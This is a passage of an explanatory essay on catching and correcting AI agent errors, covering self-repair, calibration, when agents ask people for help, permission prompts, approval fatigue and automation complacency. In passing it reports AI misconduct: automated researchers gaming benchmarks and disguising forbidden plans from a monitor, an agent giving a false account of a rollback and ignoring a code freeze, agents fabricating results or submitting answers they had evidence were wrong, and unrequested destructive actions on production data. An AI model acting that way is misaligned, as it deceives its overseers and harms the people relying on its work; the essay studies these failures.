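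Users can be very good at noticing errors when the agent's output concerns them. Georgia Tech has used SAMI, an AI social agent, in its online master's programme in computer science for ten semesters, with more than 11,000 users. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) reports that users often asked SAMI to revise its stored knowledge because the language model had made a mistake or their circumstances had changed.

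To handle these requests, Kim and colleagues added a second layer of software above SAMI's ordinary one, with an explicit description of SAMI's tasks, methods and knowledge. This layer uses the description to identify which task needs revision, then updates the knowledge base and tells the user what it has changed. Because the user notices the error and the description narrows down its source, SAMI doesn't have to diagnose itself from scratch. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on users who know the truth and report errors. Students know their own details, but an accounts clerk may not know which of two similar orders an invoice belongs to.

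### Making a repair last

Even a successful correction may affect only one run. Unless someone changes the system, the model starts the next run with the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and can make the same mistake on the next invoice from the packaging supplier.

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can usually identify the lines responsible, change them and rerun the same input to confirm that the problem is gone. A language model has no separate lines of code for packaging suppliers. The weights that contributed to the false match also contribute to much of its other output, so a change that fixes this invoice may affect others that nobody thinks to check. The model may also get the same invoice right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

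The company's quickest fix is to change the prompt to tell the agent never to match an invoice to an order under a different supplier's name. But the agent may not follow the instruction, as Lemkin found with his code freeze, and small changes in wording can have unexpected effects. In one version of the broken-calculator test by Sun and colleagues, a warning raised Gemini 1.5's accuracy from 84% to 90%. When the prompt also included a confidence score for the calculator's result, accuracy fell to 76%.

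A rule in the payment software would be harder to evade. It could block any payment where the supplier names on the invoice and the order differ. But it would also block legitimate payments to suppliers that had changed their names, and it would miss an invoice matched to the wrong order from the right supplier. As these rules accumulate, someone has to maintain them and deal with the payments they wrongly stop.

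The agent may have guessed because it had no list of suppliers' former names. If so, the company could give it one, much as SAMI's second layer updates a knowledge base. Better access to documentation might also have prevented the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback. But an agent can retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one, and AgentHallu includes both kinds of error. An outdated list can also cause new mistakes.

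Further training changes the weights, so it can help with cases that no instruction or rule anticipates. It can also damage behaviour unrelated to the original problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that reducing one failure can worsen another. It cites research in which training a model to give consistent responses reinforced its existing bad tendencies.

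Finally, the company could replace the model. The new one may handle the packaging supplier perfectly, but it will make other mistakes, and the company will have fitted its prompts and checks to the old one. Dubey's experiments show how badly a check can transfer. He calibrated a statistical alarm on healthy runs of one small model, then used it on another model with the same tasks and tools. The alarm was barely better than chance at distinguishing failed runs from healthy ones, and it went off in 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after he recalibrated it on the new model.

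### Using models to repair models

Chen and colleagues' work is also the best evidence so far that models can do some of this repair themselves. They built automated researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had them train small open models to reduce ten known failures. These included hallucination, here meaning claims that a supplied source does not support, and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

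Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks for that failure, and the agent used the scores to choose its next method. To limit side effects, the researchers disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

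The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never worked with and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When an agent optimised for only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over to others. The reductions were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

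Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison.

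Their other experiment is more relevant to a model that outperforms its checkers. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used some 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. A somewhat weaker model can therefore help to repair a stronger one, at least when an audit scores each attempt. The three authors describe this as an early study, and two of them are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

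The capability tests covered only a few skills, so the training may have damaged others. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The automated researchers needed supervision too. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but some agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, though the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

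All of this depended on benchmarks that people had built for failures they already knew about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, the automated researchers have nothing to improve against. To use the same method on its invoice agent, the company would first need a collection of payments that someone had recognised as wrong.

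## Does the agent know when to ask a person?

The clerk would find more of those wrong payments if the agent brought her the invoices it was likely to get wrong. To do that, it has to estimate its own risk of error well enough to tell when a question is worth asking.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Let e be the chance that the agent is wrong about an invoice, L the loss from a wrong payment, and q the chance that the clerk puts an error right when the agent asks. If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is e × L. If it asks, the expected loss falls to e × (1 − q) × L, but the company also pays for the question. The agent should therefore ask when

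e × q × L > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company €500 on average, because it usually recovers most of the money, and each question takes €5 of the clerk's time. If the clerk corrects every error she is asked about, the agent should ask whenever its risk of error is above 1%. If she corrects only half of them, the threshold is 2%. If the company could recover none of the €4,180, the threshold with a perfect clerk would be about 0.12%.

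The rule leaves out the damage that a question can do. If the clerk turns right decisions into wrong ones with probability f, the condition becomes

e × q × L − (1 − e) × f × L > cost of asking

With q = 1 and f = 1%, the threshold almost doubles, from 1% to about 2%.

This version also applies to the puzzle in which the clerk misjudges three invoices in 100 and the agent only one. If she decides each invoice afresh, she is right 97% of the time whatever the agent would have done, so q is 97% and f is 3%. The agent should then ask only when its risk of error is above 4%. It should not ask her about most invoices, but if its risk on a few unusual ones is 10%, the company gains by giving her those. A person who is less competent overall can therefore improve the result, provided that the agent can identify the cases on which it does worse than she would.

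That requires a separate estimate of e for each invoice. If the agent applied the rule using its average error rate every time, it would ask about either all invoices with the same stakes or none of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's success rate, so that about 80% of the runs it rates at 80% succeed. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group runs by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated agent has an error of zero.

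Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks successful runs above failed ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all possible pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices, gets 20 wrong, and reports 98% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong invoices the same confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) generalizes this, noting that a constant confidence equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which outputs are more likely to be right.

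Another agent also gets 20 invoices wrong, but it reports 85% confidence on 100 of them, of which 15 are wrong, and about 99.4% on the other 900, of which five are wrong. It is calibrated too, and its AUROC is 0.83. If the clerk always puts errors right, the asking rule has very different results for the two agents:

| | Questions | Cost of questions | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
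| Either agent, never asking | 0 | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Agent that always reports 98% | 1,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Agent that reports 85% or 99.4% | 100 | €500 | €2,500 | €3,000 |

The agent that always reports 98% has to ask about every payment, so the clerk is back to approving them all. If she corrects only half the errors, asking her saves the company nothing, while the agent with better discrimination still reduces the total to €6,750.

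Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If an agent reports 60% confidence on its good runs and 50% on its bad ones, the company can use past outcomes to convert those scores into realistic probabilities. If every run gets the same score, this conversion can't separate the good runs from the bad.

However, very small risks are hard to check. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a language model judged whether each run had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of cases. Labels of that quality are accurate enough to reveal severe overconfidence, but not to determine whether an agent's 99% confidence should have been 98%, which is the difference that matters to the invoice company.

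### How well do agents rate their own runs?

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and Tau-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and they kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Every agent attempted each task five times and rated its confidence after finishing.

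They also scored how consistently the agents succeeded or failed. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². Out of five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the output wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. An agent that handled one of the packaging supplier's invoices correctly last week may therefore fail on a very similar one today.

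Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination also generally improved on tau-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on open-ended tasks, newer agents estimate how often they fail more accurately, but they are no better at identifying which attempts failed. Better discrimination would help escalation more, since a company can correct poor calibration itself.

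These figures may overstate how well the agents can tell when a run has gone wrong. The AUROC that Rabanser and colleagues report compares successes on some tasks with failures on others, so an agent can score well just by being less confident on hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes comparing only good and bad runs of the same task. If the agent can recognise difficult kinds of invoice, the company can send those to the clerk before the agent starts. But to catch a mistake on an easy invoice, the agent has to distinguish a bad run from a good run of the same task.

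Better estimates may be available from inside the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether an agent's run would succeed. The probabilities the model assigned to its own output were the weakest predictor. Methods that read its internal representations, the numbers it computes while producing the output, were best at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones in all nine combinations of model and test environment. But a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't read those numbers.

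Timing is also a problem, because the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested rated their confidence at the end of the run, when the invoice agent would already have paid.

### Deciding during the run

An agent could instead update its estimate as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses this for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger model, but the same reasoning applies to handing the task to a person. At each step, software uses Bayes' rule to combine signals, such as how uncertain the small model is about its next word, into b, the probability that the finished answer will be right. Because a model can be confidently wrong, the software learns what the signals imply from earlier runs with known outcomes, rather than treating the raw signals as probabilities.

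Let s be the stronger model's success rate and C the cost of handing over. At the end of the run, keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of (1 − b) × L, while handing over costs C + (1 − s) × L. The small model should therefore hand over when

b < s − C/L

If s is 97% and C/L is 1%, this means handing over when b is below 96%, or when the risk is above 4%. The risk threshold is the same for the clerk who decides each invoice afresh.

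Earlier in the run, finishing the task would require more computation, so Shaikh adds the cost of the remaining steps, divided by L, to the threshold. This favors handing over at the start, but it leaves out the option of working a little longer and deciding with better evidence. In a simulation, with the simple threshold, the agent handed over 62% of cases at the first step and 68% in all, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. With a rule that allowed for waiting, it handed over only 40%, and 96.0% of the final answers were right.

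Shaikh's main result is that, with the simple threshold, errors in b raise the average cost of a decision by no more than L times the average error. In the invoice example, an average error of two percentage points could add up to €10 per invoice, twice the cost of asking about every one. Shaikh acknowledges that good calibration on average is not enough, because the bound depends on the error in each individual case. An agent that always reported 98% would be perfectly calibrated but could still be far off on the invoices that matter.

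Confident errors do the most harm. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in the simulation look like successes, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers also fell, from 47% of cases to 37%, so the small model got less help when it needed more.

Shaikh also tried the approach on 257 short programming tasks, with a small model that solved 62.3% of them and a larger one that solved 80.9%. At the start of an answer, b predicted success little better than chance (AUROC 0.51), but by the end its AUROC had risen to 0.76. Handing 37% of the tasks to the larger model raised accuracy to about 75%. This required no more generated text than running the small model alone, because the software abandoned many failing answers early.

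The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. The clerk may likewise struggle with the invoices that are hardest for the agent. If so, she would be less useful than her average error rate of 3% suggests. Shaikh's paper is a single-author preprint, and the test covered one pair of models on one benchmark.

### Noticing that something is missing

Sometimes the right answer depends on information that only a person has. If the purchasing department agreed a new price by phone, the agent can't find out by searching whether the invoice amount is correct. It has to notice that it lacks this information and ask a person.

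In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a benchmark for this skill in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and human experts put three to five gaps into each. In 42% of the gaps, necessary information is missing. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without saying what counts as quick. Another 36% of the gaps are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and the remaining 22% are contradictions.

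The researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Most gaps become apparent only while the agent is working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

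The agents could send questions to a simulated human. This was a language model that compared each question with the list of gaps and returned either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that hit a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking:

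Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table compares how many tasks each model passed when it had all the information with how many it passed when it had to ask. A task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

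| Model | Database tasks: all information | Database tasks: must ask | Ask-F1 | Software tasks: all information | Software tasks: must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

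The models could do most of the tasks and had a tool for getting the missing information, yet they usually failed. The researchers later tested GPT-5.5, which did much better on the software tasks but still passed only 32% of them. It passed 27% of the database tasks, and its overall Ask-F1 was 53%.

The GPT models in the table mostly asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find "stable economic conditions" in a database. According to the documentation, the column "economic_resilience" did not exist there, but the model used it anyway, an error similar to the false match with order 7731.

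Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions but did not always use what it found. The researchers examined 20 failed database runs in which it could ask for help but still pursued the wrong goal or fabricated something. In eight of them, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. A better estimate of e would not be enough for an agent like this, because it also has to act on the estimate.

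Every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so the results can't show how often an agent would bother a person about a task with no gaps. Ask-F1 also doesn't account for the stakes. Under the asking rule, an agent that makes payments should be allowed many more unnecessary questions than one that drafts emails.

The person in this benchmark can help the agent without being better at the task. A clerk who makes more mistakes than the agent can still tell it about a price agreed by phone. Trinh and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because some information exists only in someone's head. Such help only fills gaps in what the agent has been told, so it does not help when the agent has all the facts and misjudges them.

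### Can training teach an agent to ask?

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of hitting a gap.

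After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more precise questions, found more gaps and completed more of the 30 tasks held back from training. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. It may also have learned that tasks of this kind always have gaps. The rise in precision shows that it didn't simply ask more often, but a fair test would include tasks with nothing missing.

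An earlier method, ReHAC, trained a separate model to decide at each step whether the agent or a person should act. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, rewarded this model for good results and subtracted a penalty for every human intervention. The penalty represents the burden of asking a person. In tests with real people on questions that required several searches, raising the penalty from 0.06 to 0.1 lowered the rate of human intervention from about 78% to 25%, and the answers got worse. With the penalty subtracted, sharing the work still scored higher than leaving everything to either the person or the agent. But the agent ran on GPT-3.5, and in many of the other experiments GPT-4 took the place of the human.

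A policy like this learns from outcomes when to involve a person, so it doesn't need an explicit estimate of e. But training fixes how much weight the policy gives the clerk's time. Shaikh therefore recommends keeping the estimate separate from the decision, so that the company can raise the threshold without retraining anything if the clerk becomes busier.

### When several agents need the same person

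So far, the asking rule has assumed that a question costs €5 no matter when the agent asks it. But if the clerk serves several agents, each question may also hold up the others. If answering one question delays three other invoices, at a cost of €2 each, the question costs €11, and with a perfect clerk the threshold rises from 1% to 2.2%. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, mention that when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can already adjust the point at which its customer-service agents escalate.

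Their own paper, from October 2026, models several purchasing agents that share one manager. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be in the company's records. In each period, the agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also send the manager a question, continue while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

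Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after two it falls to 14%. How long the agent should keep searching depends on how bad it is to interrupt the manager. In one example where the manager is available half the time, an agent with no other work should ask immediately if an interruption is no more than 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay. If it is eight times as bad, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

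An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. The manager can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one of the paper's examples, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% with one more unit of work. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask.

The right order for the questions also depends on the whole queue. In another example, purchase A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and the chance is only 10%. If these are the only two, the manager should answer A first. Now add purchase C, which is even less urgent but can't proceed without her. She should then answer B first and leave A to a search of the records, which will probably find the answer and free her for C. No priority score calculated for each purchase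 separately can give the right order in both situations.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, its costs were on average 0.07% above the best possible, and 18% to 31% below those of three simple rules, such as always asking. In tests with agents running on gpt-6.1-sol, where searches were expensive, it cost 11% less on average than a version that ignored the queue when the manager was rarely available, and the same when she was always available. Each comparison used only ten sets of four tasks, and the savings varied widely.

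Wang and colleagues assume that an agent always recognises when information is missing and never acts on a guess. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, agents often failed to do this. Wang and colleagues also assume that the manager's answers are always correct, which amounts to setting q to 1.

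## Do people catch the errors they are asked to check?

An agent that chooses its questions well still depends on the answers. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the clerk answers correctly, but people did far worse in a test that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve individual commands before it runs them. In "auto mode", an automated check reviews each tool call instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approval.

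Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

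The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of the 116 that it missed. Perhaps both tended to miss the less obvious commands, but six catches are too few to say much.

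Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and used the result to justify changing the default setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no data to lose, and a developer protecting a company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the test, so readers can't tell how well it separates dangerous commands from harmless ones.

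Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random and flagged sessions aren't typical.

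Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is reasonable if the person reviews a few actions and knows that each one matters. Review would be much less useful if the person had already responded to dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Going by the reported figures, people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer.

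Yan's participants had only supervision to do, and they made just 18 decisions, more than a third of which should have been refusals. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work, and each faced one bad command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. The studies also used different kinds of bad action, so comparing them directly would be unfair. Still, the 13.6% figure is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

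Purely as an illustration, the checker formula can be applied to these catch rates. With an error rate of 1% per step, a checker who repaired 13.6% of errors would raise success over 100 steps from 37% to 42%, and one who repaired 89% would raise it to 90%. But refusing a dangerous command is different from repairing an ordinary error, and many errors look much less suspicious. A payment against order 7731, for example, looks like any other payment.

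The same catch rate would also raise the risk of error at which the agent should ask. If each question costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €500, asking a clerk who corrects 13.6% of errors is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above about 7.4%, compared with 1% for a clerk who corrected every error.

### Approving commands and approving plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because it included commands that people clearly should have refused.

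Many users also try to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

Users treat plans very differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted because it describes the work as a whole, but a single command may require technical knowledge to understand and often arrives while they are thinking about something else.

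This suggests that a person is more useful at the planning stage and before a few consequential actions than at every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every action. It also notes that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Approval fatigue means people get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

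The 39% figure needs some caution, though, because users may reject a plan after changing their mind or because they prefer another approach, and nobody planted bad plans to see whether users would catch them. A good plan can also be carried out badly. "Find the order, compare the totals and pay" is what the clerk would want the invoice agent to do, but it doesn't show that the agent will match the invoice to the wrong order. The agent therefore still needs to stop before a large payment, even when the clerk has approved the plan.

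Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

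Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through ran automatically under an "allow" rule; participants approved the other 133 themselves. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Reducing the number of prompts evidently isn't enough to make people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

Building the rules from a user's past approvals would also be risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the clerk has approved 200 payments in a row without reading them, a system could mistake her fatigue for willingness to allow such payments.

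### Why watching is harder than doing

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. The best-known account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), covers chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible but leaves them the rest. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

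Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people lost visual attention within about half an hour of watching something where very little happened. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A permission prompt has the same weakness, because people can click it without reading it.

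Taking over is difficult for a different reason. An operator who controls a process by hand keeps a running picture of its state, including what just happened and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have it when the alarm sounds, and must either act on very little information or lose time finding out more.

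Researchers now call this picture situation awareness. A NASA training presentation argues that a higher degree of automation helps more when the system works but causes bigger problems when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation. It suggests that making the system more transparent can reduce those problems. For example, if the invoice agent gives up after 40 steps, a short, accurate list of the payments it made would help the clerk more than the full trajectory.

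Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but an agent that invents a result hides its failure.

Even when people look at the right information, they may trust the machine too much. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) distinguishes complacency from the related effect of automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads to errors of omission, as when the clerk overlooks a duplicate invoice because the agent didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when she approves a wrong payment because the agent reported a match.

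According to the review, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. A memo telling the clerk to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much. Having a second clerk approve the same payments may not help much either, particularly if each assumes that the other has checked.

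Changing the job is more promising. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. The company could let the clerk process every twentieth invoice herself, without seeing the agent's answer. This would take back some of the time the agent saves, but it would keep her familiar with the work and give the company independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

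Even attentive operators could still miss errors. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic systems because the systems do the job better than the operator, and then ask that same operator to check them.

### Showing people where to look

How an agent presents its work affects how many errors people find. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat log with a workflow view of the agent's run. In every task, participants judged the run correctly more often with the workflow view, although the size of the difference varied. In one task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location. In another, it had read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but had not used them to filter out old reviews before adding more.

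Errors like these are hard to find because every step seems to have worked. The agent did read the CV and the spreadsheet, so to notice the mistake, a person has to check what the agent did with the information.

A simpler summary can increase overreliance on an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested different ways of presenting the steps of agents that operate a computer. Participants relied too much on the agent, and did so more when the presentation emphasised the overall process over the execution of each step. This is another reason to interpret the rejection rate for plans cautiously. A plan is easy to understand partly because it leaves out details that an agent can get wrong.

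People may also expect the agent to fix its own mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants looked for errors in agents' runs, including runs of the cooking game Overcooked. In three of the Overcooked trials, they noticed an unexpected result but failed to find the first error that had caused it. The agent had carried on after that error, and they said they had expected it to correct itself later. Agents often fail to notice their own errors, so a mistake can go uncorrected if the user relies on the agent to fix it.

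### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they rarely need it. She suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on skills their operators had gained through manual work, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

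The clerk's successor, hired after the agent arrived, might never have matched a difficult invoice alone. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors performed worse unaided after they had used AI.

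In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI into routine practice, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared only two periods, so a change in the patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the decline.

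A more recent Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

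| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Using the AI apparently had no lasting effect on the doctors' skill.

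The trial was too small to settle the matter. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The studies also counted different kinds of growth. Routine use of AI might reduce unaided detection under some conditions, but the evidence so far is mixed.

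Neither study tested people who only approve an agent's work, so they provide little evidence about such jobs. A doctor with AI assistance still handles the instrument and examines the bowel throughout the procedure. A clerk who clicks "approve" gets far less practice, so her skills might fade faster.

### When there is too much to check

An agent can also produce more work than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main program.

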